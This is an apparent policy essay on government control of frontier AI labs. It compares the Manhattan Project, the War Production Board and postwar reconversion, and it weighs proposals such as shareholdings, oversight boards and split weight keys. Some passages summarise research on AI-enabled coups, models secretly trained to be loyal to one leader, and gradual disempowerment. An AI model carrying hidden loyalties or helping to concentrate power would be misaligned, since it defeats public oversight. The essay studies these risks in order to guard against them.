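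That brings him closer to Cheng and Katzke than the word "nationalization" suggests, since the owners might keep their stock in either case. Their main disagreement is over whether the government would put everyone under one command. Cheng and Katzke listed 13 groups of measures that officials could use separately, from audits to control over computing power. They thought a complete takeover unlikely because AI had attracted more than $1 trillion in private money, involved tens of thousands of people, and was closely tied to the other businesses of companies such as Google. Shareholders would also fight it, and most politicians believed in competition.

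Events in 2026 fit Cheng and Katzke's forecast better than Aschenbrenner's, though the date he predicted has not arrived. Officials temporarily kept two labs' models off the open market without owning either lab. But the obstacles Cheng and Katzke mention are all drawbacks that a president might accept if he or she thought a model could decide a war or escape human control.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, observes that governments have left most military technologies in private hands and that controlling the last steps of production can be enough. For instance, the Army could leave aluminum to Alcoa so long as it controlled the bombers. This works less well if the finished model is dangerous before anyone builds it into a weapon. One reader of the essay raised the possibility that a government might recognize AI's importance only after good models and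 the chips to run them had spread too widely to control.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, be developed by private companies that investors anywhere can own. The government would set safety rules and could stop a company from training or selling a model, but it would promise not to nationalize the company or impose special taxes on it. Some data centers would be abroad to make seizure harder. Bostrom thinks property rights are sturdier than any institution people could create quickly, and that rivals such as China would have less reason for hostility if they could buy shares.

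He also argues that private ownership would be fairer to the world. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership. A project owned equally by all Americans, who are 4.2 percent of humanity, would score about 0.96. The gap is small, and it may be smaller in practice because founders and early investors own so much of the labs. The comparison also counts a share in a company and a vote in an American election as the same sort of influence.

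A more serious problem for Bostrom is that a future Congress could repeal the promise not to seize the companies. The foreign data centers are meant to make repeal less tempting, but they would also put computing capacity out of the government's reach in an ordinary military emergency.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman takes the opposite view of ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), where he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy executives. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and he expects the companies to destroy office jobs the way deindustrialization destroyed factory jobs. Outsiders cannot see inside the labs, so they cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to attract investors. Ackerman sees the issue as one of sovereignty and thinks the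 public should decide.

*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) argues that the government should take over frontier labs without compensating their owners, and that it could use the Defense Production Act to do so. It responds to readers who took the original proposal for a bailout, partly because France had paid generously for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. Neither the act nor the Constitution now allows uncompensated takeovers, so the plan would require changing both. A takeover under a defense law would also probably give security agencies more control over AI, which is in tension with the proposal's objection to AI embedding itself in the security state.

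Adam Thierer, writing for the free-market R Street Institute in June 2026, opposes every version of government control from profit-sharing to full ownership. He argues that officials would replace competition with their own choices about which companies and methods to support. Companies would compete for political favor, and the country would lose the private investment that has kept it ahead of its rivals. A government with a stake in AI companies could also press them to change what their models tell people. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to all companies.

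Thierer's best historical example is the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the federal board that controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the board protected the airlines from competition, and he helped abolish it. The example supports Thierer's warning about licensing, especially now that the large labs know the secret testing rules and smaller developers don't. It is a weaker argument against a temporary order to supply the Army first. Because Thierer treats a shareholding, a license and ownership as one danger, he leaves little room to ask which would do the least harm.

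### The Manhattan Project and the War Production Board

People usually cite the bomb project as the precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects ranging from early development to treaties and domestic safety rules. Nobody has studied the WPB nearly as much for lessons about AI, though its job was in several respects more similar to state direction of AI.

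| | Manhattan Project | War Production Board |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Make a weapon that had never existed | Get more from industries that already existed |
| Customers | One | The services, the allies and civilians |
| Companies | A limited number of contractors, mostly in new government plants | Thousands of firms, in their own plants or leased ones |
| What workers knew | Usually not the purpose of their work | Usually what they were making |
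| Outside scrutiny | A few leaders of Congress | Public hearings and the press |

The Manhattan Project also depended on the WPB. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves, who had just taken charge of the bomb project, asked Nelson for the right to use the highest priority rating. By Groves's account, Nelson refused until Groves said he would have to tell the president that the WPB would not cooperate. The WPB could put this one customer first because it needed only a small part of the country's output. The project cost about $2 billion, less than 3 percent of what the country spent on the war in 1943 alone. A national AI project would lack this advantage, since it might need a large share of all the leading chips and would compete directly with the labs' customers.

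In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks nuclear comparisons have misdirected AI policy, but she finds one useful. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model. But the harm from a model comes later, through whoever misuses it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent to selling a powerful, improvable tool to the public. She argues that the government needs time to deal with that misuse.

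Her point favors the WPB as a model for most of the work. The labs already exist and sell to millions of people, and a government would have to decide how much service to preserve for them. The Manhattan Project is a better guide to the narrow task of creating a capability nobody has yet shown to be possible, for which officials cannot write a bill of materials. It is a poor guide to secrecy because physicists began holding back their papers on uranium before anyone had built a reactor, whereas a secret AI project would start with methods companies around the world already use.

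Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that people in uncertain situations turn to history and tend to pick a story with a comforting end, such as the managed nuclear arms race. The same objection applies to comparisons with the War Production Board (WPB), because the United States won the war and had an economy large enough to withstand a good deal of confusion.

### Staff and officials' judgment

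Opponents of state control often say that the best researchers would leave. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* suggests that they might move to countries that let them pursue profits and new ideas. Some researchers leave private labs too, such as Jacob Coxon, who, according to Ackerman, quit Anthropic in 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

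The bomb project kept nearly all its scientists. Joseph Rotblat, who left in late 1944, is the only one known to have resigned for reasons of conscience. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the others' reasons for staying, and thinks they closely resemble those of AI developers today. He concludes that people will very probably build superintelligent AI if it is possible.

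The Manhattan Project's physicists were working during a war. Many had fled Hitler and feared a German bomb, and they had nowhere else to do the work. AI researchers have rich employers competing for them, and some are citizens of other countries. Even in wartime, the Army had to drop its plan to put the scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, in uniform after two leading physicists objected. The University of California ran the laboratory instead. Many senior scientists left within months of the war's end. A government could therefore probably keep most researchers through a real emergency, but it would need to leave them with a civilian employer and good pay, and it should not count on keeping them for years.

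The objection that officials cannot judge research is better supported. In 1941 a British committee reported that an atomic bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who headed the American government's uranium committee, locked the report in his safe without showing it to his colleagues, and the scientist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had responded. Officials later made up for their ignorance by spending money. Groves, an engineer, could not know which method of making bomb material would work, so he built plants for several at once.

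The government already has the equivalent of those parallel plants, because several labs are pursuing frontier AI with somewhat different methods. It would lose this insurance if it merged them. Officials who cannot tell which lab has the better idea can still test the finished models and buy from more than one lab. They would need more technical staff of their own to design those tests, or the labs would in effect be evaluating their own models.

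### Secrecy and safety

Groves tried to tell each worker only what the job required. This nearly caused a disaster at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The physicist Richard Feynman, whom Los Alamos sent to help, recalled that the Army agreed to explain the danger only after he said Los Alamos could not otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, broke Groves's rule by insisting on weekly meetings there where scientists could discuss the whole problem, which is partly why the project moved fast.

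The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked much better against Americans than against the Soviet Union, which had several spies inside the project and obtained the design. In 1943 Truman's committee began asking about a large, unexplained plant in Washington state, but stopped when Stimson asked it to. Bostrom notes that Truman learned what the project was only after he became president.

Secrecy could also make the public distrust AI. An essay in Lawfare compares AI with nuclear power, which by the essay's count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but is still associated with bombs. Accidents abroad and high costs also hurt nuclear power, so the comparison is weaker than it seems. Still, a government would find it hard to answer suspicion of a secret AI if it could not show the public its evidence.

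Officials can reduce the damage from secrecy by limiting it mainly to weights and training methods, which they have good reason to hide. They have much less reason to hide testing rules, accident reports and the criteria for stopping a model. In 2026 the administration did almost the reverse when it kept the review rules secret while the labs sold the models to the public.

Combining the labs would also remove a check on safety, because competing labs and their customers find faults that a developer misses or would prefer not to mention. Supporters of a single project can answer that competition is itself a danger. As Bostrom says, a company that gives up a harmful product may leave the profits to another. A single project would not have to skip tests to beat a domestic competitor.

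Whether that gain outweighs the loss depends on who could stop the project, and this is the subject of Hastings-Woodhouse's paper. She does not say whether the government should centralize AI. She asks how it could limit the risks if it did, and proposes seven features:

- Regular reports on what the models can do, and protected ways for staff to object
- Agreed points at which work must stop, with both engineers and leaders able to call an emergency pause
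- A board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to block a new model
- Internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe
- A group that follows rivals' progress and plans for crises such as stolen weights
- Research on ways to verify an international agreement
- Limits on how far AI may take over the project's own research

The labs' safety policies in 2025 called for new tests whenever "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method, had grown by a factor of two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would have tested six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. Hastings-Woodhouse would also require tests on a regular schedule, perhaps quarterly, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying a system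 that American intelligence agencies set up around 1959, which within a year cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

The bomb project shows why staff need more than permission to complain. In July 1945 about 70 scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb against Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on public terms. They sent it through official channels, and it apparently never reached him. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a process that must resolve each objection, with someone else presenting it so that the objector stays anonymous. She would also set the board's powers in law. That is probably the most important of her proposals and the hardest to get, because a president who wanted a secret project would be reluctant to ask Congress to give a board the power to stop it.

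A company that runs a government plant can provide some of the missing check. DuPont's engineers built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, with about a third more fuel channels than the physicists thought necessary. When the first large reactor unexpectedly shut down in September 1944, the engineers were able to restart it by using the spare channels. A lease with an experienced company would keep some of that independent judgment, which a project whose staff all answered to one general would have to create.

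### The race with China

Critics say state control would both lose the race with China and speed it up. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese developers sell competing models. The GPT-5.6 delay lasted 12 days, which is too short to matter when Chinese labs are months behind. Delaying every new model three months for review could use up much of that lead, at least in sales, although the labs could continue their research in the meantime.

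A national project might have the opposite effect by persuading China that the United States was seeking a decisive advantage. The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. American scientists began working on it because they feared that Germany was ahead. By late 1944, captured papers showed that the Germans were far from building one, but the American project continued, and only the physicist Joseph Rotblat left. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its own program after Hiroshima and tested a bomb in 1949.

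Neither danger rules out state control, but together they weigh against a public race to AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders of any project to remain free to abandon the race if they cannot make the technology safe. She also wants them to work on verification from the start so that an agreement with China is possible. That would be easier through testing and security rules than through a huge project whose budget, staff and promises to Congress would make stopping look like defeat.

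### A slow build-up and a sudden crisis

If the dangers and military uses of AI grow gradually, the most likely form of control is testing that labs cannot realistically refuse, combined with stricter security rules. Washington has already put much of this in place without passing a new law, spending heavily or running a lab itself. The companies can accept it because they keep their customers and investors. Congress may put parts of it into law in 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects more congressional oversight and advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. A lab tired of private requests might prefer a published rule that it could challenge in court. The government might also acquire shares in the labs, but probably more to give the public some of the profits than to direct research.

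In a sudden crisis, such as a war over Taiwan or a series of AI attacks on power grids, the government would more likely issue compulsory orders to the existing labs than merge them. It would need their computing power and staff within days. Merging labs that use different chips and software would interrupt the work at the worst time, and even the Manhattan Project took almost three years from Groves's appointment to the first test. Roosevelt also relied on existing companies in 1940, when the emergency was less sudden. The main exception would be a lab that had lost control of its model or weights. Officials would probably take over that lab's data centers at once and leave the legal argument for later.

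Orders would work less well if the crisis lasted a year or more and the government wanted new models as well as more use of existing ones, because it cannot order people to have good ideas. Government ownership with a company as operator would then be the more natural next step. A single national project would still be unlikely unless officials believed that one breakthrough would settle the conflict, or that competition among the American labs was the main danger.

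## Giving control back

A government that takes control of an industry in an emergency eventually has to decide when to stop. American officials began arguing about this in 1943, two years before the war ended. They called the return of factories to civilian work "reconversion."

### The dispute over reconversion in 1944

In December 1943 the government shut down four aluminum production lines, the first cut in its wartime supply of materials. *Postlude to War*, another part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history, reports that Nelson wanted companies whose war contracts had ended to use the spare metal. In June 1944 he announced that manufacturers could build one working model of a postwar product and order machine tools for civilian work. They could also ask their local WPB office for permission to make civilian goods with idle workers and materials, a procedure he called spot authorization.

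The Army feared that workers would leave munitions plants for jobs that would outlast the war. It appealed to Byrnes, who postponed spot authorization until August 15. The services also asked Roosevelt to remove Nelson, and Roosevelt sent him on a mission to China. Nelson's successor, Julius Krug, kept the plan. But the fighting in Europe went on longer than expected, and the German counterattack in December raised the Army's needs so much that spot authorization almost stopped.

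The Army was right about the length of the war, but the plan was too small to threaten munitions output. By February 1945, according to the War Production Board, officials had approved $710 million of civilian production, about 1 percent of the value of munitions made in 1944, and companies had made only a small part of it. Nearly three-quarters of the applications came from plants with fewer than 50 workers.

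Companies also worried that competitors would resume civilian work before them. Some people wanted every firm in an industry to wait until all of them could resume, which Nelson called physically impossible. Officials would probably hear the same complaint if they released AI labs from government work one at a time, because the first lab released could take the others' customers.

### Contracts and controls in August 1945

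The Army assigned no one to plan the sale of its surplus until 20 days after the armistice of 1918, according to *Disposition of Surplus War Property* (Steinmeyer, 1969). Contractors waited a long time for their money, and some never got it. Congress prepared earlier in the Second World War. The Contract Settlement Act of July 1944 let agencies pay contractors part of a claim at once or guarantee them a bank loan, and it limited the government's chief auditor to checking for fraud afterwards.

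The War Department canceled 70,848 contracts in August 1945 alone. By the end of the year, agencies had settled about 251,000 of the 303,000 contracts canceled during the war. The settled contracts covered just under half of the $64 billion in claims, and many of the hardest cases remained.

On August 9, Truman asked Krug to keep several controls for the time being, including limits on hoarding and the allocation of scarce materials for low-priced goods (letter, Truman Library, 1945). Japan surrendered within a week. By the end of August, the WPB had abolished the Controlled Materials Plan and most priority ratings. Of the board's 400 controls, 40 remained, including those on tin, crude rubber and lumber, according to a report in Utah Digital Newspapers (1945).

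*Creating the Civilian Production Administration and Terminating the War Production Board* (Truman, 1945), the November order that closed the board, transferred its powers to a successor and left its existing rules in force. Closing the board therefore did not end its controls, which officials had to revoke separately.

Lifting the production controls quickly made prices harder to hold down, because price controllers had relied on them to keep demand in check. Some officials had wanted to keep more of these controls during the transition. Consumer prices rose about 18 percent during 1946, as price control also broke down.

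### Who got the aluminum plants

The government also owned about $15 billion of war plants. Steinmeyer cites a conservative estimate that these would increase the country's prewar capacity by a quarter. Some reformers wanted the government to keep them to guarantee jobs. American Affairs recounts that Senator Robert Taft had feared a similar outcome in 1940, warning that a corporation like the DPC would be "gone forever from the care of Congress."

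Instead, Congress told the government to sell. The Surplus Property Act of 1944 required the attorney general's approval for the sale of any plant worth more than $10 million, so that sales would not strengthen monopolies. The government also had to send Congress a detailed report before selling any plant that had cost $5 million or more. The three-member board in charge disagreed so often that Congress replaced it in July 1945 with a single administrator, a post that went to Stuart Symington.

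Aluminum was the hardest test of giving control back. In March 1945 an appeals court ruled that Alcoa's prewar monopoly on the raw metal was illegal. *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (Knox, 1950) explains that the court postponed choosing a remedy until it knew who would get the government's plants.

According to Time, Symington first proposed a subsidy on terms much like those Jones had given Alcoa during the war. Reynolds Metals eventually leased two Arkansas plants for five years without a subsidy. The rent on one of them, Jones Mill, was between $535,000 and $1,070,000 a year, or 2 to 4 percent of the plant's $29 million cost.

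The other plant, Hurricane Creek, used low-grade ore, which nobody could process economically without Alcoa's patents. Early in 1946, with the antitrust case still open, Alcoa agreed to license the patents free of charge. Henry Kaiser took over plants in Washington State and Louisiana.

In 1948 Alcoa made 652 million pounds of raw aluminum, twice its 1939 record, but this was only 52 percent of American production. Reynolds made 27 percent and Kaiser 21 percent. Knox declined to break Alcoa up, though he ordered its main shareholders to choose between their stock in Alcoa and their stock in its Canadian affiliate.

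The plant sales ended Alcoa's monopoly, but other conditions helped. Reynolds had started smelting during the defense buildup, demand was growing, and the court could still have broken up Alcoa if the company had obstructed its new rivals. Even with three producers, the industry was not very competitive. Alcoa still had about 80 percent of their combined sales of finished products other than sheet. The government took much longer to sell its synthetic rubber plants, keeping most of them until 1955, largely because it considered them important to national security.

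### Why the government could withdraw

Japan's surrender gave every agency the same date to work to, and most had plans ready by the fall of 1944. The WPB also accepted that its limits on civilian goods existed to meet war needs, so it would have to relax them when those needs fell.

The War Production Board's main law, the Second War Powers Act, would expire unless Congress renewed it. When Congress did so in December 1944, it gave companies five days to challenge a board penalty in court before the penalty took effect. The board doubted that this added much to companies' existing rights, but the expiry date had at least made Congress reconsider the law.

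The government could also withdraw more easily because most companies had kept their own managers and knew what they wanted to make next. Families had savings to spend and had been waiting years for cars and refrigerators. Many officials also wanted to go home. The WPB's staff fell from 22,847 in February 1943 to 12,963 at the end of 1944, and the number of executives on loan from companies fell by a third in 1944.

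The Korean War began three weeks after Knox's ruling, and the government was soon rationing aluminum again. Price controls on the metal ended in February 1953 and the fighting ended that July, but the government kept its first claim on metal for the military and the atomic program. The Cold War had no surrender to mark its end, and Congress has since renewed the main powers of the Defense Production Act more than 50 times.

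### Which conditions hold for AI

| What helped in 1945 | Would it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| A recognized end to the emergency | Yes after a war; doubtful if the emergency is AI itself or competition with China |
| Laws that expired | Partly; the DPA's main powers expire, but voluntary testing agreements and export controls can continue indefinitely |
| Companies with their own managers | Yes, unless the government merges the labs |
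| Customers waiting | Yes, though some may have moved to foreign models |
| Property the government could return | Yes for buildings and chips, no for copied weights |
| Officials who wanted to leave | Less certain if AI does much of their work |

An order giving the Pentagon first use of a lab's chips during a war over Taiwan could end with a ceasefire. But if the government took control because models had become dangerous, each more capable model would be a reason to keep control. Officials would have to decide at the start what measurable condition would end it, when they would know least about what to choose.

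The government gave up its smelters when it sold them, but it could return a lab's model weights and still keep a copy, and no inspector could be sure that every copy was gone. A copy would lose its commercial value as better models appeared, which would reduce the problem over time. But it could still do whatever it did when the government copied it, such as searching millions of private messages for signs of dissent.

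The last row of the table may matter more than it seems. Running the wartime controls took thousands of people, many of whom had better-paid jobs to go back to. If AI systems handled the applications, inspections and penalties, a government could maintain the controls with far fewer staff and at little cost.

### AI and the concentration of power

Some researchers fear that a government with advanced AI would not need to give up power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who seizes power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. Enough refusals can stop him, but AI could do the work of those who refuse. The danger would be greatest if AI systems obeyed one leader, if somebody had secretly trained them to favor him, or if a small group had capabilities that nobody else had.

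*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that can happen without a plot. Governments listen to citizens partly because they depend on their taxes, work and military service. If AI supplied most of the work and tax revenue, officials would have less reason to listen, even if elections continued.

Part of this argument came up in practice in 2026, in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was partly about mass surveillance. In January, a month before Hegseth's deadline, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies should use AI to defend themselves but not to spy on their own people.

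The usual reply is that private control carries a similar risk. Amodei listed AI companies among those who might misuse the technology to take power, and *AI-Enabled Coups* applies its argument to both heads of labs and presidents. A lab's chief executive could have a model trained to be secretly loyal to him, and the Army could later adopt it. Voters cannot remove him, and outsiders have little right to inspect his work.

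Both dangers are hypothetical, since nobody has taken power this way. State control still looks somewhat more dangerous, because a president already commands the army and the federal police and might need AI only to replace the people who could refuse an order. A company would first have to defeat the government or make it dependent. That obstacle disappears if one lab becomes the government's only supplier. The worst arrangement would probably be a single project answering to one person, whether or not the state owned it.

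### Expiry dates and reports to Congress

The history of the Defense Production Act suggests that an expiry date does little if renewal becomes routine. One way to strengthen it is to require the government to show why it still needs the power. Judge Knox of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York kept Alcoa under the court's supervision for five years, with the possibility of an extension. When the government asked for one, the court refused in *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1957).

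An AI law could similarly make compulsory orders lapse after a year unless officials proved to Congress that a stated condition, such as a shortage of computing for the armed forces, still existed. Individual orders should also lapse when the law does, since the WPB's rules stayed in force after the board itself had ended.

The expiry date would be working as a safeguard if Congress dropped or narrowed a power at renewal and the number of orders fell, as the number of War Production Board orders did. If Congress renewed every power unchanged several times in a row, the date would have become a formality.

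Regular reports would give Congress a basis for that decision. Each could list the orders issued, the computing time taken, the agencies that used it and the objections from labs or staff. Congress would need technical staff with security clearances, because most members could not judge the figures themselves.

If an auditor found an error by comparing a report with a data center's own records, and officials changed a decision as a result, that would be better evidence that oversight works than punctual reports, which would prove very little. If auditors never found anything wrong in a program of this size, they would probably be seeing too little of it.

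### Dividing control of the models

Governments could also make sure that no single office controls a powerful model. The simplest method is to buy from several labs, so that a hidden loyalty in one model would not affect the others. A stronger method is to encrypt the weights and give separate keys to two bodies, such as an agency and either a court or an independent board.

The Pentagon would fairly object that a commander in combat cannot wait for a judge, so the second key should apply only to work such as domestic surveillance, policing and retraining the model. At present the government has nearly sole control of any copy of Claude it installs.

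An unannounced drill could test the arrangement by having one keyholder refuse a request while auditors check that the model does not run and that nobody uses another copy. Even a successful drill could not rule out a copy made before the keys existed. A board that had never refused a real request would also deserve suspicion.

### Selling the government's shares

In theory, shares are the easiest form of control to give up, because the government can sell them. Klaassen objects that the current federal holdings have no exit strategy. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* proposes that the government decide how it will exit before it buys shares, and also show that it has legal authority, a clear purpose and no better tool.

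The bank and car company bailouts of 2008 and 2009 are a mildly encouraging precedent. The Roosevelt Institute notes that officials negotiated those deals one at a time, with no consistent approach. Even so, the Treasury had sold its last shares in the insurer AIG by the end of 2012 and in General Motors by the end of 2013. But those were rescues, which had a natural end when the companies recovered, and a stake in a thriving AI lab has no such end.

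Patterson and Mallaby report in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that OpenAI has offered the government 5 percent of the company. *Equity as Tribute*, an economic model published in July 2026, shows why owners might agree to such a deal even if they don't expect to benefit. A government that can hurt a company through regulation can first increase the threat and then obtain shares for almost nothing. Rules about selling the shares would therefore come too late to prevent the main abuse, which happens when the government acquires them. The officials who regulate labs should have no part in negotiating for shares in those labs.

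If the government did take the 5 percent, an independent trustee could sell a twentieth of it every quarter and finish in five years, without voting the shares in the meantime. The main test of this rule would be whether the trustee kept selling on schedule when the price was low or the president wanted something from the company.

Some supporters of public ownership would not want the government to give up its shares. The Nation (2026) reports Senator Sanders's estimate that his plan could transfer $7 trillion to the government, but argues that money is a fairly small part of the reason to hold shares. People who want the public to have a lasting say in AI would have to rely on other safeguards, such as publishing every vote the government casts and giving Congress a role in choosing who votes on its behalf.
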